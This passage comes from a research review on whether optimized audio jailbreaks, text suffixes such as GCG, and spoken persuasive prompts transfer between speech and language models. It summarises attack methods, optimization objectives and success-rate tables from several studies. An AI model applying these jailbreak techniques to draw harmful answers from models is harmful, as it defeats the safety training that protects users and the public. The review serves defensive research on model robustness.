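Both papers suggest that similar speech models share weaknesses. But these attacks succeed if they cause any wrong transcript, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes an attack that is closer to a jailbreak in this respect, a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper stop before transcribing anything. It succeeds more than 97% of the time, but only on the Whisper model it was optimized for. Making one sound work on several Whisper models required including all of them in the optimization. So even between closely related models,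 attacks that need a specific output transfer less easily than attacks that only need to cause errors.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) concludes that the way the vision encoder's output enters the language model plays a critical role in transfer, a factor that neither hypothesis includes. The paper found partial transfer between models that started from identical weights and then received extra data or further training. Transfer failed between models trained in one stage and models trained in two, where the first stage trains only the connecting layers.

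SpeechGuard's comparison of two Flan-T5 models, one of which had an extra first stage of training, closely resembles that experiment but uses audio. It suggests that two models may need matching adapters, as well as matching encoders and backbones, before an attack reliably transfers between them. This is tentative because the evidence comes from a single pair of audio models.

### Better predictors than shared parts

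In AUDIOJAILBREAK, the identity of the target explains far more of the variation among the 71 transfer rates than anything it shares with the source. The table breaks down this variation, and its last three rows show how much each fact adds once the target is known.

| Known fact about a pair | Share of variation it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Which model is the target | 76% |
| Which model is the source | About 3% more |
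| Whether the backbones belong to the same broad family | About 1% more |
| Whether the encoders started from the same Whisper checkpoint | About 0.2% more |

Targets that refuse more plain requests also tend to be harder to attack with audio optimized on another model. Across the ten targets, the rank correlation between the number of plain requests a target handles safely and its average transfer rate is about −0.7. The number for each target comes from the sample sizes behind the matrix.

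The test's design doesn't guarantee this pattern. Easy requests don't count, so a permissive model could in principle have resisted the rest as well as a strict one. But a correlation across ten models is imprecise, and some weak models may have avoided harmful answers only because they answered badly.

The four SpeechGuard models rank in the same order on how often they handled plain recordings safely and how well they resisted transferred audio attacks. The Flan-T5 models did best on both, followed by S-Mistral-FT and then S-Mistral.

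A model's safety on plain requests does not always predict how vulnerable it is to transferred attacks. SpeechGPT handled far fewer plain recordings safely than S-Mistral did, but attack audio optimized on the Flan-T5 models succeeded against it less often. In the GRM test, MERaLiON refused many more plain requests than LLaMA-Omni2 did but was equally vulnerable to the perturbation optimized on Qwen2.5-Omni.

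A backbone's reputation for safety predicts transfer less well than measured behavior does. Chen, Song and colleagues describe the safety training of LLaMA-Omni's backbone as very strict and suggest that this is why direct attacks did comparatively badly on the model. But LLaMA-Omni was the third-easiest of the ten targets for transferred audio.

Perturbation strength could also explain which transfers succeed. The only two high rates in the GRM test came from the one perturbation that covered every frequency band. Of the two Flan-T5 sources in SpeechGuard, the one with the louder perturbations transferred better to both Mistral targets, which also hints at an effect of strength.

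Perturbation strength doesn't explain everything, however. AUDIOJAILBREAK and the audit both tested audio optimized on LLaMA-Omni against Qwen2-Audio. AUDIOJAILBREAK allowed changes a hundred times larger per sample than the audit did, yet its audio failed in all 500 tries. A target that refuses firmly enough can apparently resist both loud and quiet perturbations.

The last alternative explanation, retraining, could reconcile some of these results with the encoder hypothesis. If developers change an encoder substantially, models that list the same checkpoint no longer share effectively the same encoder. This could explain the weak transfer between the GRM models, since Qwen2-Audio and at least some of the others used Whisper-large-v3 only as a starting point. It can't explain the low transfer rates in SpeechGuard, where the encoder was identical.

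Wang and colleagues also found that closely related Whisper models aren't interchangeable. They normally use Whisper-large-v3 to choose which frequency bands to change. When they used a faster version, Whisper-large-v3-turbo, the white-box success rate fell from 81.73% to 54.88% on LLaMA-Omni2 but by less than three points on Qwen2-Audio. The turbo version differs mainly in the part that writes the transcript, so the encoder may not have caused the drop, but the result does show that knowing a model's family does little to predict how an attack will behave.

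### How much so few pairs can establish

The attack failed to transfer between the two Flan-T5 models, even though they share both an audio encoder and a language model backbone. This one well-controlled failure is enough to reject the claim that sharing either part guarantees transfer, although another attack might behave differently on these models.

It is much harder to tell whether sharing an encoder or language model helps a little. AUDIOJAILBREAK has only seven pairs of models with the same Whisper checkpoint, and several models appear in more than one pair. Given the spread from random regrouping, the data are compatible with a true gain of four or five points and also with no gain. Two pairs have identical backbones, but both consist of successive models from the same developers, so the backbone's effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else those models have in common.

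The tests also don't cover newer models that replace the encoder entirely. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder of about 0.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. If the encoder affects transfer even modestly, audio made on Whisper-based models should succeed less often on Qwen3-Omni than its refusal rate alone would suggest, but no one has yet reported testing this.

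## Why does audio optimized on one model usually fail on another?

The best-supported explanation is that optimization fits the change in the audio to one network's weights, even when a different change would have worked on both that network and another. Most of the evidence comes from speech recognizers, where researchers can test one sound on several sizes of the same model. Differences in the frequencies that models depend on probably explain less than they first appear to. The adapter and the language backbone plausibly matter a great deal, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers don't yet know whether audio transfers better when it resembles speech.

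### Sounds fitted to one network

Suppose an attacker takes one small step that lowers model A's loss. To a first approximation, the same step changes model B's loss by:

−c · |g_A| · |g_B| · cos θ

Here g_A and g_B are the two models' gradients with respect to the audio, θ is the angle between them, and c is the step size. The step also works on B if the gradients point the same way, but does nothing there if they are at right angles. With 480,000 samples to change, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√480,000, or 0.0014. So a transferred change can do more than random noise only if the two networks react to some of the same details. The formula describes only the start of a real attack, because the gradients change over its many steps.

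Speech recognition researchers ran into this problem before audio-language models were common. According to *Hearing the Unspoken*, Abdullah and colleagues (2022) found that targeted attacks, which aim for one particular transcript, are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognizers. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that one earlier set of attacks failed to transfer because they were overfitted to DeepSpeech, the recognizer used to make them. It also suggests that transfer may depend more on how robust the attack's features are than on how similar the two models are. As support, it cites CommanderSong, an attack that worked on a second recognizer after its designers used a random noise model to make it more robust.

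Robustness to noise doesn't seem to be enough to make jailbreaks transfer, though. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to their GRM attack on Qwen2-Audio, it still succeeded on 95 of 104 requests, compared with 96 without it. But their perturbation for that model isn't among those they report as transferring strongly.

*Muting Whisper* gives the clearest example of a sound that works on new recordings but not on new models. Its sounds silence Whisper by making it output the marker that ends a transcript. The researchers optimized each sound on audiobook recordings for one version of Whisper, and it still silenced that version on more than 90% of clips from TED talks, television and other sources. But the success rate was 0% in all six transfers they tried between the tiny, base, small and medium versions, and the transcripts were as long as with no attack.

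The researchers attribute this to the end marker having no sound of its own. Every Whisper model has to connect roughly the same sound to the word "boy", but each can represent the end marker differently. To check this, they measured how similar the marker's output vector is to the vectors of ordinary words, and how much those similarities change from one model to another. Between the tiny and base versions, the similarities change by 1.24 on average for an ordinary word and by 6.54 for the end marker.

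However, this measure doesn't predict transfer well. The researchers expect a shared muting sound to exist for models below a cutoff, which they set two standard deviations above the average for ordinary words. Yet five of the six transfers that scored 0% are between models below the cutoff. The English-only tiny and base models are far above it, at 12.13 compared with a cutoff of 6.30, but they do share a muting sound. One sound optimized on the English-only tiny, base and small models together silenced the tiny model 98.4% of the time and the base model 99.1%, though it never silenced the small one.

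That result shows that a sound can work on both models, but optimizing on the tiny model alone didn't find one. The sound it produced silenced the tiny model 99.7% of the time but left the base model's transcripts at full length. Presumably many different sounds silence the tiny model, only a few of those also silence the base model, and the tiny model's gradients don't point toward those few.

The same could easily be true of audio jailbreaks. The argument about missing sounds doesn't carry over directly, because an opening such as "Sure, here is" consists of ordinary words. But if many different changes to the audio can make a model begin that way, an attacker who uses only one model's gradients will usually find one that works only on that model.

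Attacks that only need to cause errors transfer more easily, presumably because more sounds count as successes. *Hearing the Unspoken* trained a network to generate disruptive noise for each recording. In the most effective set-up, noise fitted to the recognizer wav2vec 2.0 raised that model's word error rate from 2% to 35.6%, and raised the error rate of another recognizer, HuBERT, to 19.1%. Noise fitted to HuBERT raised HuBERT's error rate to 21.2% and wav2vec 2.0's to 12.0%. White noise at the same volume had almost no effect on wav2vec 2.0, so drowning out the speech doesn't fully explain the transfer.

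The researchers point to three differences that could explain why Whisper-small resisted these attacks. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform as input, learned mostly from recordings without transcripts, and predict characters for each short frame of sound. Whisper takes a mel spectrogram, learned from transcribed speech, and writes its transcript one token at a time, so the surrounding words can make up for a damaged stretch. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The differences also can't explain most of the failures among audio-language models, because nearly all the models with continuous encoders in the jailbreak tests start from Whisper.

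### Do models depend on different frequencies?

Wang and colleagues suggest that models respond differently to changes in different parts of the spectrum. If an attack on one model changes mainly the frequencies to which that model is sensitive, it could miss the frequencies that matter for another. Their GRM attack gives each frequency band k of the spectrogram a score:

score(k) = J(k) / T(k)

J(k) is the total size of the gradient of the jailbreak loss in band k, and T(k) is the same quantity for the transcription loss. A band scores high if changing it affects the jailbreak a lot and the transcript only a little. The highest-scoring bands differ across GRM's four Whisper-based models. T(k) comes from the original Whisper-large-v3 in every case, so the differences must come from J(k), which depends on each model's encoder, adapter and backbone.

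Choosing the best-scoring bands helps, but an attack can also work without them, in many different parts of the spectrum. When Wang and colleagues picked the 48 bands at random on Qwen2-Audio, the attack still succeeded on 86 of 104 requests, ten fewer than with the best-scoring bands.

In their audit of AdvWave-P, Chen, Kim and colleagues removed one frequency band at a time from the optimized change, left the speech itself alone, and played the result to Qwen2-Audio. With nothing removed, the attack succeeded on 76.7% of requests.

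| Band removed | Share of the change's energy | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10.0% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 8.9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7.2% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 10.5% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 14.6% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 14.7% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24.2% | 5% |

The high frequencies look the most important, since removing the top band leaves almost nothing of the attack. But the top band also holds the most energy. Ranking the bands by energy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the damage their removal does, with only two pairs of neighbors swapped. Four bands are therefore one place out of order, and Spearman's rank correlation is:

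ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 · 4) / (8 · 63) ≈ 0.95

Here d is the difference between a band's two ranks and n is the number of bands. When the researchers redrew the bands so that each held an equal share of the energy, most of the apparent ranking disappeared, and removing any one band cut the success rate to between 7% and 16%. When they used 16 narrower bands, one just below 8 kHz did stand out, but they treat that result as unresolved because they had no matched control.

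A finished attack seems to need nearly all of its frequency bands. In a test on 50 requests, Chen, Kim and colleagues started from plain speech and added back the eight bands of the optimized change one by one, least important first. The attack succeeded 8% of the time with six bands, 28% with seven, and 80% with all eight. But an attack can use different frequencies if it is optimized with only those available. When the researchers optimized new changes on 20 requests using only a random half of the spectrum, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the whole spectrum.

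The audit weakens the frequency explanation but doesn't refute it. It shows that an attack can collapse when it loses a frequency band even if the model has no special dependence on that band. GRM's rankings avoid this problem because Wang and colleagues compute the scores before fitting the perturbation, so the perturbation's energy can't distort them. The audit's usable results come from one model, so they can't show whether models differ. Its direct test of GRM's rule, which used a different attack from GRM's, was inconclusive. Optimizing within the frequencies that the rule selects succeeded on 15 of 20 requests (75%), compared with 75% to 95% for random selections of the same size.

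The audit's energy figures are also evidence against frequency as the main cause. The changes optimized on Qwen2-Audio have about 47% of their energy below 2.5 kHz, and those optimized on LLaMA-Omni have about 45%. The two attacks were spread over the spectrum in much the same way, yet neither transferred to the other model. Similar energy doesn't prove that the models are sensitive to the same frequencies, and the attack on LLaMA-Omni was weak even on that model. Still, the differences in GRM's rankings probably result from how differently the networks process sound, rather than being a separate reason why transfer fails.

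### What happens after the encoder

Even if two models have identical encoders, each passes the encoder's vectors through its own adapter to its own backbone. The attacker optimizes the audio for only one of these combinations.

Training pushes both adapters to handle ordinary speech similarly, since each has to convey the words to its backbone. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* exploits this by optimizing a faint noise that, when added to almost any recording, makes Qwen2-Audio's encoder output vectors similar to those it produces for a synthesized spoken command. The model then usually transcribed the recordings as exactly that command, such as "Unlock the door", while random noise of the same size never worked.

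In principle, such a noise should also change the words that any other model with an identical encoder takes in, because that model's adapter can read speech vectors too. But if the noise imitates a spoken harmful request, a well-trained model will refuse it just as it would refuse the speech.

An ordinary optimized jailbreak has to make the backbone comply with a request it can still recognize. The vectors this audio produces need not resemble those of any real sound. Adapters learn only from real recordings, so two adapters that handle speech similarly may handle these unusual vectors quite differently. This would explain why attacks rarely transferred between SpeechGuard's two Flan-T5 models, which have separately trained adapters.

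Some results from Qwen2-Audio fit this account. In the audit, a simple classifier distinguished optimized audio from speech with ordinary noise or compression almost perfectly, so the attack takes the model outside the range of everyday distortion. But the classifier worked about equally well on the spectrogram and on the backbone's internal vectors, so the result doesn't show where in the model the difference starts to matter.

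Chen, Kim and colleagues also found that removing a band is more likely to break the attack if it shifts the model's internal vectors more, even after adjusting for the band's energy. This link is stronger deep in the backbone than at the adapter's output, which is consistent with the backbone playing a large part in the attack's success. But it is only a correlation, and the researchers couldn't identify a decisive layer by replacing internal vectors one layer at a time.

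The attacker's target text may also suit some backbones better than others. WhisperInject, the attack in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, first searches for a harmful answer that the model itself can produce, then optimizes a harmless-sounding recording to elicit that answer. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* compares this target with the model's ordinary response, found without any search, and with a harmful answer written by a different language model. Each target was tested on 23 requests, and the answers were scored with StrongREJECT.

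| Text the attack aims for | Success on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Success on Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer found in the model itself | 20 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Harmful answer from another model | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| The model's ordinary response | 4 of 23 | 2 of 23 |

The low success in the bottom row is unsurprising, since a model's ordinary response to a harmful request is often a refusal. In the first two rows, the audio was optimized toward harmful text, but targets in the model's own wording worked better, especially on Phi-4-Multimodal. If each model has answers that are easy to elicit, audio optimized to produce one model's wording may push another model toward text it is unlikely to write.

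This may hinder transfer, but the researchers didn't test that by playing the finished audio to other models. They also didn't control for text length or for how likely the model was to produce each text before the attack, and either could account for some of the gap. Model-specific wording can't be the whole reason transfer fails, because many attacks target a generic opening such as "Sure, here is" and still usually fail on other models.

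### Does speech-like audio transfer better?

Some optimized changes may carry meaning, although the explanations so far treat them as meaningless patterns that happen to work on one network. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) found signs of this in *I am bad*. They optimized recordings on SALMONN to make it produce 66 insulting sentences, then paired the recordings with harmful written prompts that the model normally declines. On prompts about the groups insulted in those sentences, the best recordings succeeded up to 65% of the time.

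SALMONN uses a version of Whisper to process audio, so the researchers could follow how the transcript of each recording changed during optimization. Whisper first transcribed one piece of music as "Perfect Love", but after 100 rounds the transcript was "I'm a bigot man!" A spoken question about the world's highest mountain became "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world" after 500 rounds. Human listeners can't make out these words in the noise. Many of the transcripts were in the first person, and the jailbreaks' success tended to jump when the language became especially unpleasant. SALMONN's second encoder, which labels sounds, also began classifying the optimized noise as speech.

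Gupta and colleagues note that optimized images transfer poorly between models while optimized text transfers better, and ask whether audio might transfer because it takes on properties of text. This is plausible, because a change that works because it contains hateful speech should affect any model that can recognize the words, unlike a change that exploits one network's weights.

This remains a hypothesis, partly because every experiment used SALMONN. The transcripts also come from Whisper, whose encoder is part of SALMONN, so the words may be an artifact of Whisper that an unrelated model wouldn't pick up. And because the target outputs were insulting sentences, the audio may contain insults simply because insults in the input make insults in the output more likely. Audio optimized for an opening such as "Sure, here is" might contain nothing similar.

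The researchers' results also show that an attack can work without hidden speech. When they kept the change inaudible or hard to notice, the transcripts stayed the same, but the attacks still succeeded between 7% and 40% of the time. The audio in AUDIOJAILBREAK also seems to contain no hidden speech, since Whisper could still transcribe it correctly. Its low transfer rates are therefore weak evidence about whether audio with hidden speech would transfer better.

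A direct test would start with two sets of sounds optimized on SALMONN, one that Whisper transcribes as toxic first-person speech and one whose transcripts the optimization left unchanged. The sets should be equally loud and equally successful on SALMONN, so that neither has an advantage. Researchers would then play both sets to other models, including some whose encoders are unrelated to Whisper. As controls, they would also play unoptimized noise and a synthetic voice reading the toxic transcripts.

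If meaning helps audio transfer, the speech-like sounds should succeed more often than the others, even on models without a Whisper encoder, and the synthetic voice should have a similar effect. If the speech-like sounds do better only on models with a Whisper encoder, the shared encoder is the more likely cause. If the synthetic voice works on the other models but the optimized sounds don't, those models respond to the words but can't detect them in the noise. If the speech-like sounds transfer but the synthetic voice has no effect, something other than the words must cause the transfer.

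## Do optimized text suffixes transfer better than optimized audio?

With one source model and one try, optimized text suffixes transfer about as badly as optimized audio to targets with thorough safety training. Their reputation for transferring easily comes mostly from 2023 results in which strings made with small open models also worked on ChatGPT. Those strings were optimized on several source models at once, and the highest success rates count a request as a success if any of several strings worked. Fluent jailbreaks, which persuade or mislead a model in ordinary language, transfer much better than optimized text or audio, even when a synthetic voice reads them aloud.

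### How a text suffix is optimized

A text suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a written request. The standard method for finding one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It has the same goal as most audio attacks, which is to make an affirmative opening y likely:

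minimize over s:  −log P(y | x, s₁ … sₘ),  with every sⱼ from the model's vocabulary

Here x is the request and s is the suffix, which has m tokens. The last condition is the main difference from audio. An attacker can change a waveform sample by any small amount and so follow the gradient directly, whereas a token can't be changed slightly, only swapped for another token. GCG therefore uses the gradient as a rough guide to which swaps might lower the loss, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

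This restriction makes text harder to optimize, but it may help the result transfer. The suffixes in the 2023 paper have 20 tokens. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ such suffixes, which gives an attacker about 300 bits of choice. A thirty-second recording has 480,000 samples, so an attacker who could only raise or lower each sample by a fixed amount would still have 480,000 bits of choice. With that much freedom, an optimizer is more likely to find a solution that depends on the quirks of one network.

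Text also reaches every model in a similar form. Models split a string into tokens differently, but they all learned what the pieces usually mean from large, overlapping collections of text. Even a suffix that looks like nonsense consists of fragments of words, code and punctuation that appear in other models' training data, whereas a change to a waveform may not resemble anything in that data.

Optimized text suffixes can still overfit to the source models. In one run that Zou and colleagues tracked, success on other models rose during the first half of the optimization and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models did not get worse.

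### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimized each suffix on 25 requests, then tested it on 388 others. Their source models were Vicuna and Guanaco, open chat models descended from Meta's LLaMA, and the targets in this table were commercial models of the time:

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
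| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from two Vicuna models, better of two | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from two Vicuna and two Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Each of these suffixes was optimized on more than one model. In the bottom row, the attacker also gets up to four attempts per request, much as with ASR₂ for audio. In the PaLM 2 column, the model answered each prompt eight times, and one harmful answer counted as a success. If the answers were independent, a 31.7% success rate over eight answers would mean about 5% per answer.

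The rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are still far above both baselines, so something specific in the suffixes carried over. The second baseline is an especially useful control because it adds unoptimized text with a similar purpose, much as random noise is a control for optimized audio. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Adding the Guanaco models as sources greatly raised the rate on Claude 1 but slightly lowered it on GPT-4.

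Zou and colleagues report success close to 100% on several open target models, but they took the best of three suffixes for each model. On one of them, Pythia-12B, just asking for an answer that starts with "Sure, here's" worked equally well. They also optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B alone, and these nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, but this shows transfer from a single source only to closely related models.

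### Later tests between open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack on 13 open models under stricter conditions. They optimized three separate suffixes for each source or group of sources and averaged the results instead of picking the best. Each model gave one answer per request, with greedy decoding. They then subtracted the no-attack baseline:

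ΔASR = max(0, success with the suffix − success without it)

On average, suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B, or on the same groups of models that Zou and colleagues used, did not raise the success rate on Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B. They did transfer to some other models, including MPT-7B, and those from the Vicuna sources also transferred to Guanaco-7B.

Meade and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. The Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models went through preference optimization. The other models' developers relied on fine-tuning, which only trains a model to imitate example answers. However, the suffixes also did poorly on one of the fine-tuned models, OpenChat-3.5-7B.

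Suffixes optimized on the preference-trained models did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. This is limited evidence about transfer, because the suffixes optimized on Llama2-13B mostly failed on that model too. They added only four points there, or one request in 25, and two of the three never produced a harmful answer. The suffixes from Vicuna are better evidence, because Vicuna is easy to jailbreak directly.

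The same paper shows that a text model can learn to refuse plain requests without learning to resist transferred attacks, although the two seemed linked in audio. Saferpaca-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on a few hundred safety examples, gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of plain requests across five sets, but suffixes from other models often worked on it. Qwen2-Audio, the hardest target in AUDIOJAILBREAK, fits the text pattern because it went through preference optimization, but unlike Llama 2, it is easy to jailbreak using its own gradients.

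Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG rarely finds transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible. In their transfer tests, they scored suffixes on the same requests used for optimization, which should make success easier.

### What makes a suffix transfer?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They made 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and measured how each suffix changed the model's internal state. Earlier research had found that many language models have a refusal direction, a direction in their internal space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

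v = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests)

If a is the model's state after reading an input, the suffix's push away from refusal is:

push = a(request) · v − a(request + suffix) · v

In all four models, suffixes with a larger push worked more often on requests they had not been optimized for. The size of the push was the strongest predictor in three of the models. In the fourth, Vicuna, how strongly the request itself pointed toward refusal mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests predicted little. Measurements of the refusal direction are fairly stable. *AnchorRep* (2026), which describes a defense against transferred attacks, recomputed the direction on Llama-3-8B with different random seeds and got nearly identical results, with a cosine similarity of about 0.995.

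To test whether the push causes success, Ball and colleagues then added it to the optimization objective. On Llama 3.2, the share of successful pairs of suffix and request rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and fell when the new term was too strong. The effect is real but small. Nearly all of these pairs combine a suffix with a request it was not made for, so the 1.4% starting figure means that text fitted to one request rarely works on another, even on the same model, at least when the model is well defended. SpeechGuard's optimized audio had the same weakness.

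Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen-2.5-3B, the less strictly trained model, than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama 3.2, where their success rate was very low. Similarly, audio transfer depends more on the target model than on the source model.

Another explanation focuses on how similarly two models represent their inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open text models. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found every prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in that model's internal space. Two models count as similar if they largely agree on which prompts are neighbors:

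similarity = (neighbor pairs found in both models) / (neighbor pairs found in either model)

The researchers then ran 33 known jailbreak strategies on 313 requests. A prompt's strength on one model predicted well whether it would work on another if the two models were similar, but only sometimes if they were dissimilar. This doesn't give a transfer rate, because strength on one model can rank prompts correctly even if very few of them succeed on the other. Most of the evidence also concerns a fixed collection of prompts, not optimized suffixes.

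Angell and colleagues did include suffixes in one experiment. They trained a source model to imitate the target's answers to harmless questions, which raised the similarity between Qwen-2.5 14B and Gemma-2 27B from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, suffixes optimized on the retrained source worked better on the target than suffixes from the original source. The training may have changed more than the measured similarity, but this experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation.

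*One Leak Away* (2025) reports a related result for models fine-tuned from Llama2-7b-chat. Using only the original model's internal states, a simple classifier predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak prompt would work on a fine-tuned version left out of the classifier's training. The useful signal was in the layers from about the 15th onward.

These findings may explain why a shared encoder or backbone predicts audio transfer so poorly, since models with the same parts can still represent an unusual sound differently. Measuring how similarly two models represent sounds would be a more direct test than comparing their components.

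### Comparing suffixes with audio on equal terms

A fair comparison needs one source model, one attempt and a known baseline. In the tests by Meade and colleagues that meet these conditions, suffixes transferred to some fine-tuned models but added almost nothing on the preference-trained ones. Optimized audio looks similar. Its transfer rates averaged 14% in AUDIOJAILBREAK and 8% in SpeechGuard, and were close to zero on Qwen2-Audio.

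Two differences in set-up make audio look better in this comparison. Most of the audio changes only had to work on the recording they were made for, whereas Meade and colleagues used one suffix for 25 requests. The two audio studies also exclude requests that succeed without an attack, while ΔASR is the success rate over all requests minus the baseline. If a model already answers 20% of plain requests and a suffix raises that to 36%, ΔASR is 16 points, but the suffix succeeds on at least 20% of the requests the model had refused. Text suffixes might therefore transfer somewhat better than audio under identical conditions, but these studies can't show whether they would.

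The judges also differ, and automatic judges can overcount text jailbreaks as well as audio ones. In *AnchorRep*, reviewers checked every transferred attack that the automated pipeline had flagged as successful against a defended model and found no usable harmful content in the answers.

So there is no good evidence that a suffix optimized on one model transfers better than a sound optimized on one model. Text suffixes do have a record of success when optimized on several models. The audio jailbreak tests described above all used one source model at a time, so it's unclear whether audio would benefit as much from using several. Researchers optimized one sound on three models and it silenced two English-only Whisper models, which suggests that audio might benefit somewhat.

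### Text jailbreaks read aloud

A speech synthesizer can turn any written jailbreak into audio without changing the words. In the experiments that motivated AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen and colleagues tried this with GCG and four kinds of hand-written prompt: role-play, nested fiction, example conversations and translation. On end-to-end models, the spoken versions had an average success rate of 9.1%, compared with 42.7% for the written versions. The 9.1% figure is generous, because a prompt counted as successful if any of its ten tries worked.

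The hand-written prompts failed mainly because they were too long. Their spoken versions lasted between 41 and 136 seconds on average, but Whisper-based encoders process audio 30 seconds at a time. SpeechGPT has no 30-second window, but it accepts at most 512 tokens, and the same recordings needed about 1,200 to 4,100. In one example, Qwen2-Audio answered a sample question from the start of the prompt and ignored the actual request at the end. On these models, reading out a long jailbreak usually worked less well than asking the harmful question plainly.

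GCG suffixes are short enough, but they lose information when spoken. About 7% of their characters or tokens were punctuation, which a synthesizer doesn't pronounce. When Chen and colleagues transcribed the spoken suffixes with Whisper, the word error rate was 49%, partly because the suffixes contain words that don't exist. On a cascade, which passes only the transcript to its language model, the spoken suffixes were ineffective, while the hand-written prompts still worked. On end-to-end models, only GCG helped, and not by much.

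Wang and colleagues got much higher rates when they used spoken text as a baseline for GRM. They gave each model one try per request and also tested AutoDAN, which optimizes a prompt while keeping it readable.

| Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | LLaMA-Omni2 | MERaLiON | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 19.23% | 19.23% | 25.96% | 6.73% | 17.79% |
| Request with a GCG suffix | 30.77% | 62.50% | 27.88% | 24.04% | 36.30% |
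| AutoDAN prompt | 69.23% | 92.31% | 52.88% | 88.46% | 75.72% |
| One random edit (Best-of-N) | 48.08% | 60.58% | 68.27% | 50.96% | 56.97% |
| One random edit (Jailbreak-AudioBench) | 49.04% | 71.15% | 51.92% | 44.23% | 54.09% |

Spoken suffixes had twice the average success rate of plain requests but did worse than random edits to the sound. At least one of the two kinds of edit matched or beat them on every model. Their gain could therefore come mostly from adding strange noises to the request, and little from the optimization. AutoDAN beat both kinds of edit on three of the four models, so its wording probably made a difference.

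Wang and colleagues don't specify in their main text which model they used to optimize the written prompts, so these figures may not be transfer rates. The figures are more useful for comparing two kinds of text on the same targets. Both kinds came from an optimizer and went through the same synthesizer, but the readable prompts succeeded about twice as often.

### Persuasive prompts on newer models

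*The Alignment Curse* gives the clearest test of whether written jailbreaks transfer between models when spoken. The researchers took written jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests and kept those that drew answers from Qwen3-Omni scoring at least 0.75 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. They then gave these prompts to three other open models and GPT-4o-audio, first as text and then as speech.

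In this test, PAP rewrites a request to sound persuasive, AutoDAN-Turbo searches for strategies that work, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and wraps it in a carefully formatted task. None of the three methods adjusts a suffix with gradients. The figures below are mean StrongREJECT scores over the four targets, not shares of successful attempts. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows how each method did when the researchers aimed it at the targets directly.

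| Method | Transferred as text | Transferred as speech | Direct attack as speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Plain request | – | – | 0.06 |

These prompts showed no visible drop in success when moved to a different model, whereas optimized audio in AUDIOJAILBREAK lost about four fifths of its success. The comparison somewhat overstates transfer, because the direct attacks cover all 100 requests and the transferred ones cover only those that had already worked on Qwen3-Omni. But the researchers kept more than 70 prompts per method, and even if every discarded PAP prompt had scored zero on the target models, PAP's spoken average would still be about 0.50.

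The contrast is especially large on GPT-4o-audio, where spoken PAP prompts from Qwen3-Omni scored 0.81, while the optimized audio in AUDIOJAILBREAK had a 0% success rate on harmful requests. The two tests used different requests and judges, and possibly different versions of the model, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The paper also offers a reason why speech should inherit the weaknesses of text. Developers train the audio side of a model so that spoken and written versions of a sentence produce similar internal states. Suppose the KL divergence between the two sets of states, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most δ. Then the chance of an unsafe answer can't differ much between them:

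|P(unsafe | speech) − P(unsafe | text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

For PAP on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence is 0.02, which allows a gap of up to 0.10 between the text and speech scores. The actual gap was 0.09, with scores of 0.84 for text and 0.75 for speech. For AutoDAN-Turbo, the divergence is 0.22, which allows a gap of up to 0.33, and the actual gap was 0.25. For ReNeLLM, the divergence is 3.33, which is too large for the formula to set a useful limit, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

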